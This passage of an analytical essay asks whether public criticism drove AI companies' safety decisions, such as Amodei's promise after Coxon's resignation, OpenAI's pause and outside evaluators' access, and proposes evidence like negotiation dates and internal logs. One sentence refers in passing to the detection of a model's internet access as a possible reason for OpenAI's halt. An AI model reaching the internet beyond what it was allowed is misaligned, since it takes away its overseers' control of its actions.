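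Even here, the order of events is weak evidence of causation. Amodei made his promise four days after Coxon resigned, but the reasons he gave predated the resignation, and he may have been planning the arrangement for months. OpenAI may have been responding to the public, copying Anthropic or trying to act before Congress did.

The evaluators could settle part of this by publishing the dates when their negotiations began. A draft contract from August would rule out Coxon's thread as the origin of the plan. If the terms then became much more generous in late September, pressure would be a good explanation. OpenAI's internal logs could help explain its pause. A halt within hours of someone detecting the model's internet access would support the technical explanation, whereas a delay that ended when a journalist called would suggest pressure.

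Researchers could also compare companies. If public criticism drives safety measures, the most criticised companies should have adopted more of them than others with similar models and incidents. With so few leading companies, though, this comparison could easily mislead. It may be more informative to track what companies do after news coverage fades, including whether they renew the evaluators' access on the same terms.

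Public criticism can also reach managers through their own staff, as may have happened in the revolt over Greg Brockman's political donation. An executive could then truthfully say that a decision was a response to colleagues, even if public posts had alarmed those colleagues.
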